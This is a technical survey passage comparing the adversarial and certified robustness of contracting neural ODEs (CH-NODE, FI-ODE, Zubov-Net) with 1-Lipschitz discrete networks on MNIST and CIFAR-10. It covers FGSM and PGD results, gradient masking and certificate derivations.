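The CH-NODE had the highest accuracy under every kind and strength of noise tested, by at least 18 percentage points. In the 8-layer networks, the weaker Gaussian noise lowered the CH-NODE's accuracy by less than 3 points and the ResNet's by 64.

The H-DNN is a fairer comparison for the CH-NODE than the ResNet is. It uses the same matrix $J$ and the same step of 0.1, and lacks only the damping and the small $\kappa$ term. The ResNet takes steps of length 1, so its layers can move the state ten times as far. The 8-layer CH-NODE still leads the H-DNN by 32 points at variance 0.2.

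The exact size of these leads is uncertain because the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. Averaging over ten noisy test sets evens out the randomness in the noise, but not the differences between training runs. As depth increases, the H-DNN's accuracy at variance 0.2 rises from 27% to 50% and then falls to 24%, which suggests that a single run can be far from typical.

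With 8 layers, the CH-NODE classified 89.55% of its training images correctly, compared with 99.12% for the ResNet, so overfitting does not explain its lower clean accuracy. Either the constrained model could not represent a better classifier, or training did not find one.

Tests with random noise also provide little information about the worst perturbation. Noise of variance 0.2 on 784 pixels has a typical Euclidean length of 12.5 before any clipping to the valid pixel range, far beyond any plausible certified radius for a digit. But in any one fixed direction, such as the one straight to the decision boundary, it typically moves the image by only 0.45. If the boundary is flat and lies 0.61 from an image, the noise crosses it in about 9% of draws, while an adversary can cross it every time with a perturbation slightly longer than 0.61. The 2022 paper leaves adversarial attacks to future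 work.

### Attacks on the penalised convolutional model

In 2025, Zakwan and colleagues ran attacks on convolutional neural ODEs trained with a weight penalty that promotes contraction. They trained ten networks with the penalty and ten without it on each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing).

The attacks limit the change to each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step along the gradient, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several. The table gives mean accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over the ten networks.

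| Test | MNIST, no penalty | MNIST, penalty | FashionMNIST, no penalty | FashionMNIST, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98 ± 0.3 | 98 ± 0.1 | 88 ± 0.1 | 88 ± 0.2 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.2 | 45 ± 21 | 79 ± 8 | 47 ± 4 | 72 ± 2 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 20% of pixels | 54 ± 11 | 68 ± 8 | 51 ± 4 | 57 ± 5 |
| FGSM, up to 0.03 per pixel | 42 ± 9 | 68 ± 4 | 13 ± 1 | 28 ± 2 |
| PGD, up to 0.03 per pixel | 36 ± 11 | 66 ± 4 | 11 ± 1 | 26 ± 2 |

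These results are better evidence than the 2022 experiment because the penalty did not reduce clean accuracy and the gains under attack are much larger than the variation between networks. The gain under salt-and-pepper noise is less certain. With 30% of pixels corrupted, digit accuracy was 42 ± 8% without the penalty and 48 ± 8% with it.

The noise levels in the two papers cannot be compared directly because the 2025 paper gives standard deviations and the 2022 paper gives variances. A variance of 0.2 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.45, which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in the 2025 tests.

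The attacks were weaker than the earlier ones by Yan and colleagues, who allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on handwritten digits, ten times the largest limit here. The results still cap the accuracy that can be certified. PGD with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel fooled the penalised digit networks on about a third of the images. A change of 0.03 in every pixel of a 28-by-28 image has a Euclidean length of $28 \times 0.03 = 0.84$, so the networks' average certified accuracy at any radius above 0.84 cannot exceed about 66%.

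The experiment does not show that contraction caused the gain. The penalty restricts the filter weights, and restricting weights in other ways can also reduce a network's sensitivity. The comparison networks had no penalty, so a control with ordinary weight decay, which keeps weights small, would help separate the two explanations.

Larger filters gave similar results on digits, where the penalised networks with 7-by-7 filters kept 69% accuracy under PGD at 0.03. On clothing, larger filters reduced the penalty's benefit under strong Gaussian noise. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the penalised networks' accuracy fell from 55% with 3-by-3 filters to 48% with 5-by-5 and 42% with 7-by-7, compared with 35% for the unpenalised networks. The 35% figure is the same as in the 3-by-3 experiment, so unpenalised networks were apparently not trained with the larger filters.

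### How much contraction the penalty imposed

The flow in these networks lasts only $T = 0.1$, solved in ten Euler steps. With the main setting of $\rho = 2$, the contraction condition guarantees only that gaps between trajectories shrink to 90% of their length. This would make the certified radii 11% larger than those of a flow that never expands gaps, given the same encoder, readout and margins. The guaranteed effect is too small to explain by itself the rise in accuracy from 36% to 66% under attack.

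Zakwan and colleagues also varied $\rho$ from 0.1 to 15 on digits, and average accuracy hardly changed on clean images, under Gaussian noise or under FGSM. Over that range, the guaranteed flow bound falls from 0.995 to 0.47. If the networks' robustness came from the guaranteed rate, accuracy under attack should have changed with it.

One explanation is the form of the penalty. In the earlier example with 8 channels, where all other filter entries have absolute value 0.05, the central entry must be below $-36$ for $\rho = 0.1$, below $-45.5$ for $\rho = 2$, and below $-110.5$ for $\rho = 15$. Raising $\rho$ by a factor of 150 thus makes the required entry only about three times as large. The actual contraction can also be much stronger than the guaranteed one. With a central entry of $-45.5$, the exact flow shrinks gaps to less than 2% of their length wherever all activation slopes are close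 to 1. The guarantee is only that gaps shrink to 90% of their length, because it has to cover every mixture of slopes.

The penalty may also help by removing expansion. If an unpenalised flow stretched some gaps at a rate of 10, they would grow by a factor of 2.7 by $T = 0.1$, and preventing that would matter more than a further 10% of shrinkage. The readout could then compensate for any further contraction, as the scaling argument predicts. Upper bounds on the trained networks' logarithmic norms, together with the actual stretching at test images, would show which explanation is right, but the paper reports neither.

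### Gradient masking

The 2025 attacks might also have missed harmful perturbations because of misleading gradients, a problem known as gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that seven of nine uncertified defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference relied on gradient masking.

The solver in a neural ODE is an additional source of gradient masking. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and co-authors designed SONet, a neural ODE whose weight matrices form a skew-symmetric pair with slight damping. They replaced the first layer of a ResNet with this block and trained the network on clean images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 91.57% of clean test images correctly, and 62.35% under a 20-step PGD attack with changes of up to 0.031. A ResNet trained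 on attacked images scored 76.29% and 45.24%.

Huang and co-authors then traced this surprisingly good result to the solver. Solvers with adaptive steps and a loose error tolerance produced unreliable gradients, which made PGD less effective. Two other attacks were not affected. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses a different objective with more reliable gradients, and SPSA uses no gradients because it estimates a direction from the scores of slightly altered images.

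The stability theorem for SONet does not rule out such attacks. Its proof shows that the Jacobian's eigenvalues have negative real parts, a condition that still allows gaps between trajectories to grow before they shrink. For example, if damping is small and two units have a coupling strength of 10 and activation slopes of 1 and 0.1, the logarithmic norm is about $+4.5$, so gaps in the worst direction initially grow at that rate.

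### What the transfer test can detect

Zakwan and colleagues tested for gradient masking in 2025 by generating adversarial digit images on unpenalised networks and testing the penalised networks on them. An attack that uses a network's own gradients should succeed more often than one computed on a different network. If the transferred attack succeeds more often, the network's own gradients are probably misleading.

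The penalised networks passed this test. With perturbations of 0.03 per pixel, 64.9% of their predictions were correct under PGD attacks that used their own gradients, and 89.3% were correct under transferred PGD examples. For FGSM, the figures were 68.0% and 88.3%.

This makes severe masking unlikely, but the transferred examples are a weak comparison. They may have failed because the two kinds of network have different weaknesses. If an ideal attack would reduce accuracy to 40%, PGD would still look successful at 64.9%, because the transferred examples left accuracy at 89.3%. Popovic (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warns against relying on the usual signs of masking, but that work concerns defences that add random noise inside the network.

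The design of the 2025 networks is a better reason to trust their gradients. They take the same ten Euler steps for every image, so they lack the mechanism that Huang and co-authors found in adaptive solvers. Their activation slopes never fall below 0.1, so the flow's units cannot saturate completely. Contraction shrinks the gradients, but FGSM uses only their signs, so uniform shrinkage does not weaken the attack.

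Neither argument shows that PGD found the worst perturbations. Showing this would require attacks with many steps and random starting points, an objective based on the margin, and at least one method that doesn't use gradients. The limit on perturbation size should also be increased until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy levels off at a high value instead, the attack is failing. The 2025 paper reports no such tests.

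### Stability and accuracy on colour photographs

More recent work shows how much results can depend on the strength of the attack. Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, argue that stable neural ODEs lose accuracy because the regions in which trajectories converge do not match the regions that the classifier assigns to each class. Their model, Zubov-Net, gives each class its own equilibrium and a trainable function that measures how far a state is from converging to it. The model predicts the class whose function has the lowest value, so the same functions govern both stability and classification.

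On CIFAR-10, Zubov-Net classified 91.29% of clean images correctly, close to the 91.45% of an unconstrained neural ODE. LyaNet, which trains the flow to converge exponentially, reached 88.34%. Across five attacks at two strengths, Zubov-Net averaged 57.12% accuracy, compared with 50.95% for the best earlier stable model. On CIFAR-100, Zubov-Net's lead in this average was only 0.4 points.

Luo and colleagues then ran harder tests on three of the stable models. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, when an attack can change each colour value by up to 16/255, or about 0.063. Proj-NODE enforces stability by projecting the vector field onto a stable one. The transfer attack uses examples computed on other networks, Square uses only the model's outputs, and AutoAttack combines several strong attacks.

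| Model | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Transfer | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj-NODE | 90.03 | 56.77 | 19.70 | 16.89 | 3.31 |
| LyaNet | 88.34 | 55.16 | 22.87 | 16.15 | 4.32 |
| Zubov-Net | 91.29 | 59.37 | 23.11 | 24.91 | 6.84 |

PGD greatly overestimated the robustness of all three models. The transferred examples lowered accuracy much more than PGD with full access to the network did, a warning sign that the 2025 digit networks did not show.

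The solver cannot be the only cause. An ordinary ResNet, which has no solver, kept 51.97% accuracy under the same PGD attack but only 30.99% under one-step FGSM. A well-tuned ten-step attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a one-step attack, so the PGD attack was probably ineffective. A separate comparison of solvers gives mixed evidence of gradient masking. Zubov-Net's accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 was about 53% with fixed steps and 56% to 58% with adaptive steps. But the higher adaptive figure came with the tighter tolerance, whereas Huang and co-authors attribute masking to loose tolerances.

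Adversarial training, in which networks learn from attacked examples, made a larger difference than the stability design. Networks trained this way kept 12% to 25% accuracy under AutoAttack. Combining Zubov-Net with adversarial training raised this slightly, to 25.81%, with a clean accuracy of 88.81%.

Zubov-Net is not a contracting neural ODE, because two trajectories that rest at different equilibria never approach each other. The bound $e^{-cT}$ therefore cannot apply to the whole flow. Luo and colleagues derive a different certified radius, but it requires a training loss of exactly zero. Their construction cannot reach zero loss, because their functions are finite everywhere and every trajectory would then have to converge to every class's equilibrium at once.

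One ablation by Luo and colleagues is relevant to choosing a contraction rate. In this experiment, which changed a single part of the model, they relaxed a condition that fixes how fast trajectories approach their equilibrium, allowing a faster approach. The average attraction doubled, but clean accuracy fell from 90.74% to 89.81%, and average accuracy under noise and attacks fell from 65.72% to 64.33%.

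Kuehn and Wöhrer tested a milder intervention, a penalty on early stretching, on a second toy model that applies five different vector fields in turn. Applying the penalty over the first 6 of 10 time units again widened the band of low-confidence predictions around the decision boundary. They measured this band, not whether attacks succeeded.

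## Certified accuracy compared with Lipschitz-constrained discrete networks

Neither of the two main papers on contracting classifiers, both by Zakwan and colleagues, reports certified accuracy, so a direct comparison with discrete networks is not possible. Their other measurements still give upper limits on it. The best CH-NODE's certified accuracy on digits is at most 92.4%, which is its clean accuracy. The penalised convolutional networks' certified accuracy is at most about 66% for radii above 0.84, given the results of attacks on them.

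Certified accuracy figures do exist for FI-ODE, a neural ODE with a different kind of guarantee, and for discrete networks whose layers are solver steps of a non-expansive flow.

### The nearest certified neural ODE

Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, trained neural ODEs to keep their state inside a chosen set. The first author, Yujia Huang, is not the Huang who worked on SONet. The paper's main application is a controller that keeps a two-wheeled vehicle upright, and its second test is image classification. The table gives percentages for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), with radii in the Euclidean norm.

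| Data | Model | Radius | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Lipschitz-MonDeq | 0.1 | 95.60 | 94.42 | 83.09 |
| MNIST | Semi-MonDeq, 100 images | 0.1 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| MNIST | FI-ODE | 0.1 | 99.35 | 99.09 | 95.75 |
| MNIST | Lipschitz-MonDeq | 0.2 | 95.60 | 93.09 | 50.56 |
| MNIST | FI-ODE | 0.2 | 99.35 | 98.83 | 81.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz-MonDeq | 0.141 | 66.66 | 50.51 | below 7.37 |
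| CIFAR-10 | Neural ODE, ordinary training | 0.141 | 69.05 | 56.94 | 16.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | LyaNet with a Lipschitz limit | 0.141 | 73.15 | 64.87 | 41.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | LyaNet with FI-ODE's sampling | 0.141 | 82.83 | 74.81 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | FI-ODE | 0.141 | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |

The MonDeq rows are monotone equilibrium networks. Such a network takes the image as input to a system and outputs the system's equilibrium instead of its state at a fixed time. A condition on the weights guarantees exactly one equilibrium. Lipschitz-MonDeq certifies with a Lipschitz constant. Semi-MonDeq solves an optimisation problem for each image, which is so slow that its results cover only 100 images. The 95% confidence interval for its 99% certified accuracy extends down to 94%, so it is unclear whether FI-ODE's 95.75% is better or worse.

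FI-ODE's certified accuracy at radius 0.1 is higher than the best CH-NODE's clean accuracy. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so that CH-NODE could not match FI-ODE at this radius even with a tighter certificate.

Among the CIFAR-10 models, LyaNet with the new sampling has the highest accuracy on clean and attacked images, but none of its predictions can be certified because its sensitivity to the image has no useful bound. Adding the Lipschitz limit makes certification possible and lowers clean accuracy by a few points. FI-ODE, which uses both the limit and the sampling, beats LyaNet with the limit alone by 5 points in clean accuracy and 0.84 points in certified accuracy. The second difference is harder to interpret, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.5 points and the paper doesn't report how much the image results vary between training runs.

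### A certificate from an invariant set

FI-ODE's state $\eta$ consists of ten non-negative numbers that sum to 1, one for each class. Every image starts from the same state, in which all ten numbers equal 0.1, and the image $x$ enters as a parameter of the equation:

$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} = f(\eta, x).$$

The largest number at time $T$ gives the prediction. For an image of class $y$, the set to protect contains all states in which $y$ leads. The function

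$$V(\eta) = 1 - \big(\eta_y - \max_{i \ne y}\eta_i\big)$$

equals 1 on the boundary of this set, where $y$ ties with a rival, and is smaller inside. If $V$ falls at every boundary state, no trajectory can leave the set, which makes the set forward invariant.

A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes the velocity by at most $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$ in the image. It therefore changes the rate of $V$ by at most $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, because $V$ has Lipschitz constant $\sqrt2$. The set stays invariant for every such perturbation if the clean image satisfies

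$$\frac{dV}{dt} \le -\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon \quad \text{at every boundary state.}$$

This is the margin certificate applied to velocities instead of scores. Suppose $L = 1$ and, wherever class 4 is tied with another class, its lead grows at a rate of at least 0.3. The certified radius is then $0.3/1.414 \approx 0.21$.

This condition includes neither $T$ nor a contraction rate. The original and altered images start from the same state, so contraction has no initial gap to shrink, and their trajectories may move apart as long as both stay in the set. Huang and colleagues call the decrease in $V$ a contraction condition, but it describes how one trajectory moves into a set and does not limit the distance between two trajectories.

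The condition has to hold at infinitely many states, so FI-ODE checks a grid with a spacing of 1/40, which has 41.3 million points on the boundary, and then bounds how much the condition can worsen between points. When a Lipschitz bound was used between points, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0% at a spacing of 1/20, 27.40% at 1/30 and 33.46% at 1/40. Using CROWN instead, a verifier that encloses a network's output between linear functions, raised accuracy at 1/40 to 42.27% but increased certification time from 2.8 to 240 seconds. The grid is practical only because ten classes need ten state variables, and a hundred classes would require far more points.

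The value $L = 1$ comes from using seven orthogonal layers, four of them convolutional, before the equation and orthogonal matrices inside it. FI-ODE thus contains a discrete 1-Lipschitz network like those it is compared with. Its theorem also concerns exact trajectories, but a solver step could cross the boundary even where the exact velocity points inward.

### How discrete 1-Lipschitz networks work

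A linear layer $x \mapsto Wx + b$ is 1-Lipschitz if the largest singular value of $W$ is at most 1. This limit is difficult to maintain while training changes the weights.

Orthogonal matrices satisfy the constraint exactly, since all their singular values equal 1. Parseval networks, an early method, add a penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$ to the training loss. Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step of the right length on this penalty is one iteration of a classical algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. Each iteration replaces a singular value $s$ with $s(3 - s^2)/2$, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Only a few such steps are practical during training, and the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality again, so the result is only close to orthogonal.

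A formula can enforce the Lipschitz limit throughout training. For any square matrix $\theta$, the difference $A = \theta - \theta^\top$ is skew-symmetric, and both $\exp(A)$ and $(I - A)(I + A)^{-1}$ are orthogonal. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) approximate the exponential with a truncated series on every input, so each extra term slows the network. Cayley layers use the second formula. For convolutions, they apply it in the Fourier domain, where a layer with 64 channels becomes a separate 64-by-64 matrix for each spatial frequency.

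AOL, short for almost-orthogonal layer, avoids both the series and the matrix inverse. It divides column $i$ of $\theta$ by $\sqrt{d_i}$, where

$$d_i = \sum_j \big|(\theta^\top\theta)_{ij}\big|.$$

Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the $d_i$. Each diagonal entry of $D - \theta^\top\theta$ equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. By Gershgorin's theorem, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and it follows that $\theta D^{-1/2}$ has norm at most 1. If the columns of $\theta$ are perpendicular, the result has perpendicular columns of length 1. Otherwise some directions shrink. For example,

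$$\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives a layer with singular values 1 and 0.41, so a difference between classes along the weaker direction loses 59% of its length.

The SLL layer places the same $D$ in a residual layer:

$$x \mapsto x - 2\,\theta D^{-1}\sigma(\theta^\top x + b).$$

It resembles the convex potential layer of Meunier and colleagues, but scales each unit separately instead of dividing everything by one spectral norm. To see why it is non-expansive, let $\delta$ be a gap between two inputs, $v = \theta^\top\delta$, and $S$ the diagonal matrix of activation slopes between 0 and 1. The squared length of the gap after the layer is

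$$\|\delta\|^2 - 4v^\top D^{-1}Sv + 4v^\top SD^{-1}\theta^\top\theta D^{-1}Sv.$$

Since $\theta^\top\theta$ is at most $D$ and $S^2$ is at most $S$, the last term cannot outweigh the one before it. The proof does not need the spectral norm, so it still holds if power iteration underestimates that norm.

BRONet's layer matrix, $I - 2\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top$, is a reflection when $\theta$ has fewer columns than rows. It reverses every vector in the span of $\theta$'s columns and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged, so it is exactly orthogonal.

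LipNeXt enforces the constraint in the optimiser. Its matrices start out orthogonal, and each update multiplies them by the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. This exponential is orthogonal, and a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so in exact arithmetic the weights always satisfy the constraint. According to Brau and colleagues, no such update exists for convolution filters. Instead of using convolutions, LipNeXt mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts pixels to neighbouring positions, and undoes the mixing.

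### Certified accuracy on photographs and digits

The FI-ODE radius of 0.141 is 36/255, a standard radius for 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. The table below adds the convex potential networks (CPL) and the models that Meunier and colleagues compared them with in 2021. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Size | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FI-ODE | 7 image layers and a ten-variable equation | 78.3 | 42.3 | – | – |
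| CPL-S | 20 convolutional and 7 linear layers | 75.6 | 62.3 | 46.9 | 32.2 |
| CPL-XL | 120 convolutional and 15 linear layers | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| Cayley | Large model, width factor 3 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC-10 | 10 layers | 77.6 | 62.0 | 45.0 | 29.5 |
| SOC-20 | 20 layers | 78.0 | 62.7 | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| SOC+-20 | 20 layers | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |

FI-ODE and CPL-XL have almost the same clean accuracy, but CPL-XL's certified accuracy is 22 percentage points higher. The SOC+ network uses a different activation function and adds a training term that encourages larger certificates. These changes raise certified accuracy at 108/255 by almost 6 points and slightly lower it at 36/255.

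On CIFAR-100, CPL-XL reached 47.8% clean accuracy and 33.4%, 20.9% and 12.6% certified accuracy at the three radii. SOC+-20 had the same clean accuracy but higher certified accuracy, at 34.8%, 23.7% and 15.8%.

On handwritten digits, the discrete networks of Leino and colleagues reached 63% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58, nearly eight times the largest radius in the FI-ODE results. Tobler and colleagues obtained 98.42% at the same radius, but they did so by exploiting faults in the certifier, so that figure is not a competing result. The penalised convolutional networks of Zakwan and colleagues are capped at about 66% at much smaller radii, so they have little room to improve on the 63%.

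Certification of discrete networks has extended to larger datasets and models since 2021. In that year, Meunier and colleagues described randomised methods as the only certified defences on ImageNet, a collection of photographs much larger than CIFAR-10. Brau and colleagues survey later work that includes deterministic certification on ImageNet from 2023 and LipNeXt models with a billion parameters from 2026. The largest dataset on which FI-ODE was evaluated is CIFAR-10.

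### Rules for a fair comparison

1. Use one norm and one pixel scale. The attacks on Zubov-Net that changed each colour value by up to 16/255 allow a Euclidean length of up to 3.5, about 25 times the radius of 36/255. Accuracy under those attacks says almost nothing about certified accuracy at 36/255.
2. Fix the radii in advance and report clean accuracy with them. SOC-20 beats SOC+-20 at 36/255 by a tenth of a point but loses by 5.7 points at 108/255, so a single radius can reverse a ranking.
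3. Certify the same test images, preferably all 10,000, and repeat the training. Meunier and colleagues trained each of their networks three times and averaged the results.
4. Keep the training data, encoder, readout and loss the same, and exchange only the flow for a stack of discrete layers. Tune both models for the same radius and with the same effort.
5. Certify the computation that the deployed model performs. A neural ODE needs constants for its actual solver steps or a proven bound on the solver's error. A discrete network needs upper bounds on its norms, which the 100 power iterations behind the CPL figures do not strictly provide.
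6. Separate deterministic certificates from probabilistic ones. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, winning a vote by 90% to 10% corresponds to a radius of 0.32. But the network has to estimate those shares from samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence.

The comparison between FI-ODE and CPL-XL meets the first rule and most of the third. It fails the fourth because the models differ in their image layers, loss and size, as well as in whether they use a differential equation.

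### Why FI-ODE certifies less

A loose proof could explain the whole difference. FI-ODE kept 67.45% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy at 0.141 is between 42.27% and 67.45%, a range that includes the 64.4% that CPL-XL certifies. Replacing the Lipschitz bound between grid points with CROWN recovered 8.8 points without changing the network, so part of the loss comes from the proof. The condition also covers every state on the boundary, including states that no trajectory from the common starting point reaches, and a single violation at one of those states loses the image's certificate.

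Discrete networks also have loose Lipschitz bounds. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) analysed a small digit classifier whose global Lipschitz constant was at most 14.4, which gave a certified radius of 0.028. A bound valid only near the image gave a radius of about 0.059. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also finds products of layer constants too loose, and estimates local constants by searching near the input for the point where the output changes fastest. The search can miss that point, so the estimate explains the gap between certified and observed robustness but cannot replace the certificate.

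A more specific concern with contracting flows is that classes may differ in directions that shrink faster than the guaranteed rate. Convex potential layers have the same weakness, so they offer a partial test of this concern. Where all units are active, a layer with matrix $P$ multiplies the gap between two inputs along a singular direction with singular value $s$ by $1 - 2s^2/\|P\|^2$. This preserves the length of gaps with $s = 0$ or $s = \|P\|$ and erases those with $s \approx 0.71\,\|P\|$, whereas orthogonal layers erase no gaps.

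If each layer shrank the difference between classes by only 1%, the difference would shrink by 24% over the 27 layers of CPL-S and by 74% over the 135 layers of CPL-XL. Yet CPL-XL has the higher certified accuracy at every radius in the table, so training seems able to keep the useful directions nearly intact, at least when the layers allow it. A CH-NODE with strong damping gives training less freedom to do this.

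On CIFAR-10, CPL-S was more than 10 points more accurate than SOC-10 under a ten-step attack of size 0.8, but its lead in certified accuracy at radius 108/255 was only 2.7 points. Meunier and colleagues suggest that the network is more robust than its certificate shows because their layers shrink distances more than the certificate assumes. The attack may also have been too weak, and the two results use different radii.

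Network size explains little of FI-ODE's lower certified accuracy. SOC-10 certifies 62.0% at a radius of 36/255 with only ten layers. CPL-XL has five times as many layers as CPL-S, but its certified accuracy is only 2.1 points higher.

Tuning is harder to rule out. The CPL experiments used a loss with a target margin of 0.7, which certifies a radius of about 0.5 when $\Lambda = 1$, well beyond the radii in the table. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) goes further and selects learning rates by their certified accuracy at 36/255. FI-ODE was also tuned to some extent, since the function that keeps its state non-negative was chosen partly because it improved certified accuracy. Zakwan and colleagues report no certified accuracy, so they presumably did not tune for it.

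Limited expressiveness seems less likely to hold back the flows. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. Ordinary norm-limited ReLU networks cannot represent even the absolute value without losing gradient. ODE solver steps also have the residual form, so this is an advantage for the flows. But *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* warns that more expressive networks do not automatically have higher certified accuracy.

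Based on the two papers' descriptions, generated training images don't contribute to the 22-point difference. Meunier and colleagues used only random cropping and flipping, and the FI-ODE paper's description of training mentions no extra data. Generated images matter for comparisons with newer discrete networks, which gain up to 8 points from them. At the measured rate of about 5 points per doubling of the number of images, closing a 22-point gap with data alone would take roughly twenty times as many images, if the rate stayed constant.

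### Solver steps as discrete layers

Convex potential networks are discrete, but each layer is an Euler step of a gradient flow. SOC and Cayley layers also correspond to ODEs, of the form $dz/dt = Az$, whose flows are rotations. The matrix $\exp(A)$ in SOC is the exact flow map over one unit of time, and the Cayley formula is a midpoint step. The activation function that SOC+ adds is also a convex potential layer, with a single-row matrix and no bias.

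*Dynamical systems' based neural networks* derives a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 from contracting and expanding vector fields. Each block takes four Euler steps, two of each kind. After each training update, a projection returns the step lengths to the region where the block is non-expansive. Without constraints, the same architecture comes close to 90% clean accuracy, so the vector fields can represent a good classifier. The experiment tests the constrained network with attacks, but the margin inequality used for CPL would also certify it once the norms of all layers are known.

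A CH-NODE with twelve fixed Euler steps is a residual network with twelve layers. It needs a different kind of certificate from other discrete networks only if an adaptive solver replaces the fixed steps.
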